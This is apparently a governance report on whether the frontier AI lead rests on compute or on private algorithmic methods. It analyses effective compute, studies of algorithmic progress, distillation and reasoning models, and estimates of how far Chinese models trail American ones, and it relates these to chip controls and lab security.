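# Secrets or Scale: What the Source of the Frontier AI Lead Means for Governance

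## What does it mean for an AI lead to rest on secrets or on scale?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Few companies can build one. Five of the largest developers are OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, all American or American-owned, and developers in China and elsewhere trail the best of them. The leaders may be ahead because they have more computing power than their rivals, because they know methods their rivals don't, or both. The answer matters to governments because each policy tool addresses a specific advantage. Restricting a rival's access to chips doesn't keep ideas from it, and a lab's secrecy doesn't limit who can buy chips.

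An AI model has three technical inputs: data, algorithms and computing power, or "compute". *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) adds the people who combine them. Those who think a lead rests on scale attribute it to compute, while those who think it rests on secrets attribute it to what a developer knows about the other inputs and has not published.

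### What developers do with compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). For language models, it is approximately 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates in *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The group's dashboard, *Trends in AI*, shows that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

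Training the models that reach the public usually takes a small share of a developer's total compute. The rest goes to experiments and to serving users, which means running the finished model for customers (inference). OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between research and serving in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Most research compute goes to experiments. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that the final runs behind released models took 9.6% of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024. Their estimates for two much smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, were 12.3% and 22.6%. These are shares of spending, and experiments tend to leave chips idle more of the time, so the final runs' share of actual operations is probably somewhat higher.

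The rest of the research budget pays for trial runs, generating training data and models that are never released. Many new methods come from this work. A developer with more chips can test more ideas, and can test them at a scale large enough for the results to be meaningful. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations look good in small tests and then fail in large ones. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* uses his remark to explain why research needs so much compute. Some of what looks like a secret today is therefore the result of compute that a company used earlier.

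### Effective compute

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) count one method as twice as efficient as another if it achieves the same benchmark result with half the compute. They fitted a statistical model to about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved roughly every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 14 months. At the eight-month rate, efficiency grows nearly 3x a year.

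Their estimate leaves out post-training, the training that follows a model's first broad training on text and includes reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards). Post-training has since become a large part of how developers improve their models. Epoch AI's best guess for all stages of training together is about 10x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. None of these estimates is certain enough to rely on heavily by itself.

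Efficiency and compute combine into a single quantity:

effective compute = algorithmic efficiency × training compute

A method that halves the compute a result requires has the same effect as a second cluster of the same size. Now take two developers, a leader and a follower, and divide one's effective compute by the other's:

lead in effective compute = (leader's efficiency ÷ follower's efficiency) × (leader's compute ÷ follower's compute)

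The dispute over secrets and scale is about the relative size of two factors, the leader's advantage in compute and its advantage in efficiency. These multiply, so a leader with ten times the compute and three times the efficiency is 30x ahead. An advantage in one can also partly offset a disadvantage in the other. A follower with a tenth of the compute but three times the efficiency is only about 3.3x behind.

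Fast algorithmic progress is not by itself evidence that a lead rests on secrets. A method that everybody knows raises both developers' efficiency and cancels out of the first bracket, so the efficiency ratio could be 1 even if progress were very rapid. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, therefore separate progress shared across the field from the advantages of particular developers, and both from scale and from the quirks of individual models.

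The two brackets in the formula are also less independent than they look. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM design at several sizes. Epoch AI, drawing on the 2025 paper, puts the transformer's advantage at 6.3x at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26x at 3 × 10¹⁶. The experiments were tiny by current standards, so applying the pattern to frontier models means extrapolating across about five orders of magnitude. If the pattern holds, the same published method helps developers with bigger clusters more, and part of any measured efficiency ratio comes from scale.

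Distillation means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger model, and it causes a different problem. A distilled model can reach a given level of capability with very little training compute of its own, so its developer looks extremely efficient, but much of the reduction in compute comes from work that went into the stronger model. Epoch AI points out that this kind of gain does not let the developer reach higher capabilities with as much compute as the stronger model took.

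### From ratios to months

People usually state an AI lead in months. In this report, the gap is the time since the leader reached the follower's current level. Outsiders cannot see the effective compute of a closed model, so they estimate the gap from test results. One common measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score per model. The best ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

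A ratio of effective compute converts into months if one knows how fast the leader has been growing. Suppose the leader's effective compute multiplies by g each year. Then t months ago it stood at its present value divided by g^(t/12). Setting that equal to the follower's present value and solving for t gives:

months = 12 × log(ratio) ÷ log(yearly growth)

This example uses round numbers that do not describe any actual pair of companies. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a 10x compute advantage gives a lead of 12 × 1 ÷ 1 = 12 months, and a 3x efficiency advantage gives a lead of 12 × 0.477 ÷ 1, or about 5.7 months. A company with both is about 17.7 months ahead, because multiplying the two ratios adds their leads in months.

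The tenfold rate follows from *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the opening chapter of the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He estimated that compute and efficiency each grow by about half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly 3x, for a combined rate of about 10x. More recent estimates are higher. Epoch AI's estimate of fivefold annual growth in training compute gives a combined rate of 15x a year if efficiency grows 3x, and 50x if it grows 10x.

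| Yearly growth in effective compute | Worth of a 10x compute advantage | Worth of a 3x efficiency advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 10x | 12 months | 5.7 months |
| 15x | 10.2 months | 4.9 months |
| 50x | 7.1 months | 3.4 months |

The faster the field moves, the shorter the lead that a given advantage in effective compute provides. A steady 12-month gap corresponds to a 10x difference in effective compute at the slowest of these rates and a 50x difference at the fastest. The conversion assumes that growth is steady and that capability depends only on effective compute. It works well enough for comparing magnitudes but poorly for forecasting release dates.

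### Four things that people call secrets

The word "secret" covers at least four kinds of asset, and they behave differently when they leak.

In this report, an algorithmic secret is any unpublished method, data recipe or experimental result that raises algorithmic efficiency. Methods are the most obvious kind, and include model designs, training procedures and ways of running reinforcement learning. Data recipes are choices about what a model trains on, such as which text to discard, in what proportions to mix the rest, and how to generate artificial examples. They get less attention than methods and may matter more. Epoch AI suspects that most of what researchers have measured as "algorithmic" progress came from better data, though it is not sure the figures support this.

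A lead can also rest on staff know-how. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) stress that such insights are spread across code, documents, messages, experimental systems and people's expertise, and that a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen is enough to pass some of them on. Other insights might be of little use to a rival who learned of them. One possible source of a private edge, according to *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), is innovations that suit only one firm's combination of models, hardware and supporting software.

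Model weights are a special case. The NTIA, a US government agency, describes them as numerical values that determine what output a model produces from a given input. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, given enough chips. Some developers let anyone download theirs, which makes the model open-weight. Others guard their weights closely because, according to RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the weights embody the developer's combined investments in data, algorithms and compute.

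In the formula's terms, a thief who steals the methods gets the leader's efficiency but still needs compute to use it. Stealing the weights provides a model already trained with the leader's efficiency and compute, which saves the thief the cost of training it, but the weights do not contain instructions for building the next one. Aschenbrenner made the same point in *Situational Awareness*, writing that stealing GPT-4 without its recipe would not help China much. He made an exception for a future model able to do AI research, since it could work out the recipes for the thief.

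### The levers and the two positions

Four kinds of policy recur in this debate. Chip controls are export controls that require a government licence to supply certain foreign buyers with advanced AI chips or the machines that make them. Compute thresholds set the amount of training compute above which legal duties apply to a model or its developer. A US executive order of October 2023 set one at 10²⁶ operations. Lab security covers measures to stop outsiders and disloyal insiders from taking weights or secrets. Personnel controls restrict who may work at a lab, what each person may know, and where they may work or travel afterwards.

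In February 2024, Sastry and colleagues set out the case for governing compute. They argued that compute is important because the amount behind notable AI systems had grown by a factor of 350 million in 13 years, and more compute had reliably produced better models. They also argued that governing it is feasible. Large clusters are detectable because they fill warehouses and draw megawatts of power. Chips are excludable, meaning that whoever holds one can stop others from using it. They are also easy to count and measure, and only a handful of firms can perform key steps in making them. Algorithms and weights lack these physical properties, and anyone with a copy can make another at almost no cost. The US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed.

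Much of this argument would hold even if compute explained less of the lead than its proponents think. A government might sensibly regulate compute because it can see and count it, even if another input mattered more. Sastry and colleagues concede that compute alone does not determine what a model can do, and they list algorithmic progress among the factors that could weaken compute-based rules.

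Aschenbrenner took the opposing position four months later in *Situational Awareness*, writing that algorithmic breakthroughs "will matter more than a 10x or 100x larger cluster in a few ...". He observed that efficiency had contributed about as much to progress as compute. Those gains had spread because developers published nearly everything until a couple of years earlier, but the leading labs had since stopped publishing, and he expected their private advantages to accumulate. He also expected developers to run short of internet text, and a lab that found a way past that limit would have an advantage that no number of chips could replace. He guessed that well-guarded secrets could be worth 10x to 100x in compute to American labs, while chip controls raised compute costs for Chinese labs by perhaps 3x. At the illustration's growth rate, the secrets would be worth one to two years of progress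 and the chip controls about six months.

The weak point is the step from fast progress to progress that stays private. The field advances by half an order of magnitude a year, but that produces a lead only if rivals fail to learn or rediscover the same things. In 2024 that was a forecast. He concluded that the labs needed far stricter security.

Few people hold either position in its pure form. Aschenbrenner himself called the US chip controls prescient. In late 2024 the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, sorted American opinion on AI exports into camps that favour control, diffusion or bargaining. It noted that a person can consistently support controls on chips and oppose them on software. In April 2026 Epoch AI said that compute is the biggest factor in who can compete at the frontier, and that greater efficiency probably cannot make up for having a tenth as much compute, barring a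 large enough breakthrough.

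## How much of a frontier lead comes from compute and how much from private methods?

In February 2026 Mertens and colleagues published the most direct attempt so far to separate what developers gain from compute from what they gain from their own methods. They collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, most of them from a public leaderboard of open-weight models, and compared their scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test that covers many academic subjects. They worked out each model's training compute with the 6 × N × D formula and fitted this equation:

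log-odds of the score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(training compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

The log-odds of a score p is ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), so the same gain counts for more near 0% or 100% than in the middle. The period effect measures progress shared across the field. The developer effect measures how much better or worse a company's models do than their compute and release date would predict. The remainder is specific to each model.

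An effect of size e is equivalent to multiplying training compute by 10^(e ÷ 0.79). Shared progress between the first period of the sample, which ended in September 2023, and the last, which began in July 2024, had an effect of 0.69, equivalent to 7.5x the compute. Developers differed by much more. Microsoft and Nvidia got as much from their compute as small developers would have got from about 61x as much, while DeepSeek's advantage over small developers was only 2.3x. Efficiency also varied widely among models from the same company. After adjusting for compute and release date, the gap between a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency and one at the 10th was equivalent to 41x the compute.

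These differences did little to raise the top score, because compute grew so much more. The best model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, scored 30.2% after an adjustment for guessing. The best model of the last period, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 84.6% and used about 5,000x the training compute. By the study's accounting, scale explains 77% of the first model's performance and 88% of the second's. On a mathematics benchmark, scale's share was similar, at 75% in the first period and 73% in the last. But across all 809 models, most of them far from the frontier, compute explains only 32% of the variation in scores.

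### How reliable the estimates are

Developers of large closed models rarely disclose parameter counts or training data, so Mertens and colleagues took the figures for 16 models from LifeArchitect.ai, a website that publishes estimates. Their figure of 10^27.6 FLOP for GPT-4.5 is based on one of these estimates and may well be too high. For DeepSeek-V3, whose design is public, the study uses 10^25.8 FLOP. Epoch AI's estimate for DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek built on top of V3, is about a sixteenth of that. The study's figure is probably higher because it counts all of V3's parameters as N in the 6 × N × D formula, although V3 is a mixture-of-experts model and uses only a small part of them on each token. The same overcount would inflate the figure for any closed model with this design.

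Such an error matters less for growth at the frontier than one might expect. The table splits the rise from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 into its sources. The middle column shows the study's figures, and the right-hand column shows them recalculated assuming that GPT-4.5 took a tenth of the estimated compute and everything else in the equation stays the same.

| Source of the rise in log-odds | Study's estimate | With a tenth of the compute |
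|---|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 | +2.1 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer's own methods | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | −0.5 |
| Total (parts are rounded) | +2.5 | +2.5 |

In the original figures, compute accounts for more than the entire rise, and GPT-4.5 performs worse than expected for an OpenAI model with that much compute. With a tenth of the compute, scale still accounts for more than four-fifths of the rise, so the result about growth looks fairly robust.

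A sixteenfold overcount of DeepSeek-V3's compute distorts the estimated developer effects by making the model look a sixteenth as efficient as it was. The estimates for the leading closed labs are also very imprecise. OpenAI's effect corresponds to about 10x the compute of a small developer, but the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.2x to 550x. The estimates for Anthropic (about 9x) and xAI (about 13x) are just as uncertain. xAI has the highest estimate of the three, yet Epoch AI suspects that Grok 3 and Grok 4 were inefficient for their size.

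Mertens and colleagues also ran the analysis without the 16 estimated models, and scale remained the largest source of growth at the top. This supports the finding about growth, but it provides no evidence about OpenAI's or Anthropic's methods because the check removes the large closed models.

The developer effect is also an imperfect measure of secrets. It is a single number for the two and a half years, so if a lab discovered a method halfway through, part of that method's effect ends up in the remainder. It also includes good engineering, better data and the use of other companies' models as teachers, as well as anything a rival could steal. If a lab saves its best methods for its biggest models, the equation attributes part of the methods' value to compute.

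### Explaining growth and explaining a lead

Suppose that all these figures were exact. They would explain why the best model of early 2025 beat the best model of 2023, which is a different matter from why one lab was ahead of another in early 2025. To compare two labs at the same date, subtract one lab's equation from the other's:

gap in log-odds = 0.79 × log₁₀(leader's compute ÷ follower's compute) + difference in developer effects + difference in remainders

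In a comparison between two labs in the same period, the period effect cancels, as does the 5,000x growth in compute if both labs went through it. If the labs also have equal compute, the whole gap between them comes from methods or from luck with a particular model.

If two labs each increase training compute 5,000x over two years, and only one has a private method worth a 3x increase in compute, then compute explains nearly all of each lab's progress but none of the difference between them. The 5,000x increase is 3.7 orders of magnitude, while the 3x gain is about half of one. If both labs instead used the same methods and one had a tenth of the compute, the lead would come entirely from compute.

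So the 88% cannot be used as compute's share of OpenAI's lead over Google, or of the American lead over China. Mertens and colleagues conclude that no firm or country is likely to sustain dominance without superior access to compute, but their evidence better supports the weaker claim that a lab whose compute stops growing will probably fall behind. Whether a leader needs *more* compute than its rivals depends on how much methods differ at the frontier, which is what their data measure worst.

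A separate regression on 61 larger models from major developers comes closest to measuring a lead. Its coefficients imply that OpenAI got about 4x as much from its compute as Google or DeepSeek did, and less than 2x as much as Anthropic. These figures are rough because they depend on the same guesses about closed models, and the apparent overcount for DeepSeek-V3 alone is larger than OpenAI's estimated advantage over DeepSeek.

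A better estimate would require knowing how much compute each leader has, and that changes quickly. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. SpaceX rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google, which compete with its own AI division. When leaders can rent chips from one another, a compute gap between them may not last long.

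### What reasoning models change

Mertens and colleagues left out ten reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because their data do not include the compute a model uses while it answers. When they added these models back, scale explained less of the progress at the frontier but was still the largest contributor. The omission matters because reasoning is the clearest recent example of a large gain from method.

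OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was the first reasoning model. OpenAI trained it with reinforcement learning to improve the chains of reasoning it writes out, probably starting from GPT-4o. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* fits a curve relating training compute to benchmark scores for OpenAI's earlier models. From this curve, the paper estimates that GPT-4o would have needed about 9x as much training compute to match o1 on a set of graduate-level science questions. The actual increase in training compute was probably under 20%. A similar comparison of two Claude models gave a central estimate of about 10x, within a range of 1x to 100x.

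The size of the gain depends on the task. About a tenth of the benchmarks the group examined showed essentially no improvement, while mathematics benchmarks showed some of the largest gains. In the Claude comparison, roughly half the gain came from letting the model think longer when it answers, which uses compute every time someone asks a question. A company short of chips could therefore learn the method and still be unable to offer its full benefit to many users.

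For a short while, OpenAI had a method that improved results on some tests as much as a tenfold compute advantage would have, without a larger training run. Several rivals released reasoning models within months. Private methods can therefore produce a large lead, but this episode is weak evidence that such a lead lasts.

The link between training compute and the frontier also weakened soon after the study's sample ended. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) says that OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 because it focused on scaling post-training on a smaller model. In February 2026, Epoch AI observed that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and thought better data was the more likely explanation.

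Later estimates of algorithmic progress include some of these gains but don't divide them between developers. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts many benchmarks on one scale and tracks how much compute it takes to reach a given level of capability. Its main method gives an efficiency gain of 6x a year, with intervals from 2x to 50x across families of models, and a simpler regression on the same data gives 20x. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, found that published estimates still differ by an order of magnitude and called for better data on frontier models. Researchers can't yet estimate the average rate for the field precisely, so they are not close to measuring how far one secretive lab exceeds it.

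### Can a lab with less compute out-invent its rivals?

Another approach is to ask whether better ideas could make up for having much less compute. Epoch AI doubts that a lab with a tenth of the leaders' compute can compete at the frontier. A gap that large is realistic, since in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

Such a lab could also copy its rivals' methods or train on their models' outputs, but this mainly helps it catch up. To overtake the leaders, it has to invent better methods than they do, and faster. Having few chips helps somewhat, because it gives the lab a strong reason to look for ways to save compute. The lab can also try riskier designs, since it loses less when a run fails. DeepSeek has produced several notable innovations under those conditions.

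Epoch AI thinks the richer labs have the greater advantages. The main one is that they can run more experiments, which take up most research compute. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, including about $4.5 billion on work other than the final training runs of released models. Over later 12-month periods, they estimate that MiniMax spent about $110 million on such work and Z.ai about $190 million. OpenAI could therefore spend roughly 24 to 41 times as much as these labs on finding out what works.

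If followers could simply learn the leaders' methods, they should need fewer experiments and spend a larger share of their research compute on final training runs. Denain and Wu found this pattern at MiniMax, whose share was more than twice OpenAI's, but not clearly at Z.ai. Three companies are too few to support a firm conclusion. Still, both followers spent most of their research compute on something other than final runs, so neither got its methods without spending compute of its own.

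Money also helps labs hire researchers. Junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Even after adjusting for the cost of living, OpenAI and Anthropic pay about twice as much. Rich labs also have the stronger research record, since modern transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google or OpenAI.

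That record is weaker evidence than it looks, because Google and OpenAI had many of the best researchers as well as the most chips, and Epoch AI concedes that some of these ideas may not have needed much compute. There is also at least one counterexample. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) compare DeepSeek-V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. DeepSeek reported using 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta used 30.8 million on better chips for a model that performed no better. On those figures, methods made up for an elevenfold difference in chip-hours in a single training run.

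The DeepSeek case has its own problems. Some people doubt the company's figures, and Epoch AI notes that DeepSeek partly distilled V3 from an early version of its own reasoning model, which used compute that the reported total may not include. More importantly, DeepSeek was being compared with Meta, which published its methods and was not the leader at the time. An equally rich but more efficient lab would have been harder to beat.

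Epoch AI's conclusion seems right for compute gaps of tenfold or more, though it rests on judgement and a handful of cases. It doesn't apply to competition between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. If their compute is within a factor of two or three, an ordinary gain from a private method could determine which of them is ahead.

### Methods that depend on scale

Compute and method also depend on each other, and research on individual methods gives some idea of how much.

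*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* traces the sources of efficiency gains between 2012 and 2023. Its experiments and extrapolations account for a total gain of about 3,360x at 2023 compute levels. The move from LSTMs to transformers (about 350x) and a better balance between model size and training data (3.7x) together make up 88% of that gain, measured in orders of magnitude. Both improve efficiency more as compute grows. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain from all changes might be only 20x.

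Both methods were public, so an outside observer who compared a large lab's efficiency with a small one's could easily have mistaken the difference for a secret. A method's value in compute depends on scale, so no one can test Aschenbrenner's guess that secrets could be worth 10x to 100x without knowing the scale it applies to. The 3,360x figure is extrapolated from tiny models and leaves out post-training, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size.

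Other methods work with little compute. Sanderson and colleagues trained two versions of a small language model, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, and added one improvement at a time. Three well-known improvements together gave a 3.5x gain in the smaller model, which shows that a lab without many chips can still become more efficient. But the gain fell to 1.8x in the larger model. Two methods that the researchers classed as dependent on compute hurt the smaller model and had roughly no net effect on the larger one. Two sizes are not enough to establish a trend, but a lab that ranked these methods by their results at 50 million parameters would have rejected two that did better in the larger model.

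Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the compute used for the experiments in the paper that introduced each one. Either a cap at the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, or a limit of eight Nvidia H100 chips would have ruled out only about half of them. A quarter needed almost no operations because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation. On this evidence, limits on compute would substantially slow the invention of new methods only if they were very tight.

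Among innovations that used a significant amount of compute, the compute needed to develop them is rising by about 2.5x a year, more slowly than the compute used in frontier training runs, which grows fivefold a year. Barnett's figures also leave out failed experiments, later tests at scale and all unpublished work at closed labs. Half of the innovations may not account for half of the progress, because the catalogue counts a minor adjustment and the transformer equally.

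The transformer shows how this fits with OpenAI's large experiment budgets. All the models in the original paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a machine with eight chips, which many labs could have afforded. It took far more compute to find out that the design would be worth hundreds of times its predecessor at much larger scales. Chips therefore matter less for having an idea than for learning which ideas deserve a large training run. A list of ideas that failed at scale may be among the most valuable secrets a rich lab has, and the lab could hardly have compiled it without the chips.

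Scale can also depend on private methods. The Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published in September 2026, describes an experiment that combined model recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data gave a 12x gain and better recipes only 3.7x. The researchers caution that this doesn't prove work on model design mattered little. They think it mainly made larger training runs possible by preventing the instabilities and memory shortages that would otherwise stop them. A lab that keeps such a technique private can train a model that its rivals cannot, even if they own the same chips. In a regression on training compute, that advantage would appear as an effect of scale.

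## How far behind are Chinese models, and what does the trend reveal?

Governments, research groups and individual analysts have estimated how far Chinese models trail American ones. Estimates from mid-2026 range from about one month to a year, largely because people measured different things. The source of the lead is harder to measure than its size, but compute, private methods and distillation should each affect the gap differently over time.

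### Ways of measuring a gap

The simplest measure is the difference between the best American and best Chinese scores. According to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), Bloomberg Intelligence put this difference at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and 10% to 15% over the previous year. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported around 3%. Stanford University's AI Index found a difference of 2.7% in ratings from Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers.

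Percentages like these are hard to interpret because the zero point of a rating scale is arbitrary. Top Arena ratings are around 1,500, so 2.7% is about 40 points. Under the usual formula for such ratings, a 40-point lead means voters prefer the leader's answer about 56% of the time. Adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would leave that 56% unchanged but cut the gap from 2.7% to 1.6%.

A small gap in scores can also mean a long delay. In May 2024, DeepSeek-V2 was 2.4% behind the best American model on the ECI, and Epoch AI put the delay at 14 months. In July 2026, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 3.2% behind, but the delay was about five months. American scores had barely risen in the year after GPT-4 came out, so a model that only just reached GPT-4's level in 2024 was more than a year behind.

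Months are easier to interpret, but there are two ways to count them. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes the backward-looking gap used so far from a forward-looking gap, the time the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. The two gaps are equal if both sides improve at the same steady rate, and the forward-looking gap is longer if the follower improves more slowly. In July 2026, scaling01's trend lines gave a backward-looking gap of 6.1 months and projected that Chinese models would match Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview 11 months after its April 2026 launch. Most published estimates are backward-looking.

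A backward-looking gap grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model appears, and then it can fall by months at once. By Epoch AI's scores, the best Chinese model on 15 July 2026 was Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, whose level American models had passed about seven months earlier. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 the next day, which cut the gap to 4.4 months. A new American flagship immediately widens the difference in scores but leaves the backward-looking gap unchanged.

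Most estimates also count from public release dates, although labs can use their own models earlier. Anthropic's employees had access to Mythos Preview, or an early version of it, on 24 February 2026, six weeks before its launch. Claude Fable 5, a more widely available Anthropic model with a similar ECI score, came out on 9 June. One could date this level of capability at Anthropic to February, April or June. Chinese labs have unreleased models too, so hidden progress widens the gap only if American labs wait longer than Chinese labs to release their models. scaling01 thinks more thorough safety testing in the US could add about a month.

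### Estimates before Kimi K3

Epoch AI compared Chinese and American models from January 2023 to December 2025, a period when every model at the frontier was American. For each day, it took the best Chinese model's ECI score and found the last time the best American model was no more than one point above it. The gap between the two dates averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14.

Epoch AI later measured the gap between open-weight and closed models. This resembles the gap between Chinese and American models, since nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed. The gap averaged four months from January to May 2026, but the rule for deciding when a model had caught up was generous to open-weight models. Epoch AI resampled its benchmark data many times and counted an open-weight model as level with an earlier closed one if it scored higher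 in at least 5% of the samples. Requiring a higher central score would raise the average to six months. The average difference in scores was eight ECI points, or nearly seven months of progress at the frontier's pace of 14 points a year. The same data therefore support estimates from four to seven months.

For January 2023 to October 2025, the group had found an average open-weight gap of three months, less than half its figure for China over nearly the same period. One reason is that Meta's Llama models, which are American and open-weight, led Chinese models for part of that time.

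The US government's estimate is longer. CAISI (2026), the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI treats models as students and test items as exam questions. It estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each item so that they best fit this equation:

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

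It then rescales ability so that an extra 200 points triples the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 scored about 800 points, compared with 999 for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 1,260 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. DeepSeek V4 performed similarly to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

In DeepSeek's own results, V4 was roughly level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which implied a gap of about two months. The choice of tests explains much of the disagreement. In CAISI's three mathematics tests, V4 scored 96% or 97%, close to GPT-5.5. It was much further behind GPT-5.5 on abstract puzzles (46% against 79%), rewriting software in another programming language (44% against 78%) and hacking challenges (32% against 71%). CAISI committed to its set of tests in advance, and the puzzles and the software test are not public, which makes them harder to train for.

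CAISI's method also has weaknesses. It gives equal weight to five domains, two of which (cyber and abstract reasoning) contain only one test each. Those two tests carry 40% of the weight in V4's score and the software-rewriting test carries another 10%, so half the weight falls on the three tests where V4 trailed most. Outsiders can't rerun the private tests, and CAISI estimated the hacking score from a subset of the tasks. CAISI is also part of the department that administers chip export controls, which has an interest in the result.

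For this model, though, Epoch AI's scores agree with CAISI, placing V4 Pro just below GPT-5, which was eight and a half months older. Using one model to represent a country is a bigger problem, because Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and Z.ai's GLM-5.1 came out in the same month as V4 and scored higher on the ECI. Kimi K2.6 was only about five to six and a half months behind.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers only cyber capabilities. It put recent open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier in mid-2026, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On a simulated attack on a corporate network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert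 about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI considers the simulated attacks weaker evidence because it has only a few of them.

CAISI's earlier tests also showed a gap that varied by type of task. In November 2025, CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking outscored GPT-5 on one mathematics test, 93% to 92%, but trailed it on a set of hacking tasks, 40% to 74%. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers work harder to raise scores on public ones. An index made up mostly of public tests will therefore tend to show a shorter gap.

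None of these estimates accounts for cost, and the Chinese model was cheaper on the tasks that both models solved every time. AISI calculated an average cost on those tasks of $15.17 for Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for GLM-5.2 at advertised prices. Prices reflect profit margins as well as computing costs, so this doesn't show that GLM-5.2 needed less compute.

### What Kimi K3 changed

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to release the weights within two weeks. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek V4. It ranked third on the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, behind Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but beat both in Arena's front-end coding tests. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that American AI leaders and policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind.

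Moonshot published results for Kimi K3 on 35 benchmarks. It beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. All three American models were less than two months old. scaling01 points out that 24 of the 35 benchmarks tested vision or agentic tasks, and that none tested cyber, biology or advanced mathematics. On FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, Kimi K3 scored below the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro.

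The estimated gap depends heavily on the index. On Artificial Analysis's index, which gives 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, scaling01 calculated a gap of 1.2 to 1.6 months. Kimi K3's preliminary ECI score of 155.5 gave a gap of 4.4 to 5.3 months. Epoch AI has since put the model at 157.3, still between GPT-5.3 Codex from February and GPT-5.4 Pro from March, so that estimate still holds. But the score's 90% interval runs from 154.7 to 159.7, which would allow a gap of about three to seven months even if the American scores were exact.

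Other estimates were similar. Khanna (2026), a Democratic member of Congress, wrote to the Commerce Department in August that Chinese models were potentially three to six months behind. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, from Tom's Hardware, reported an estimate by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser.

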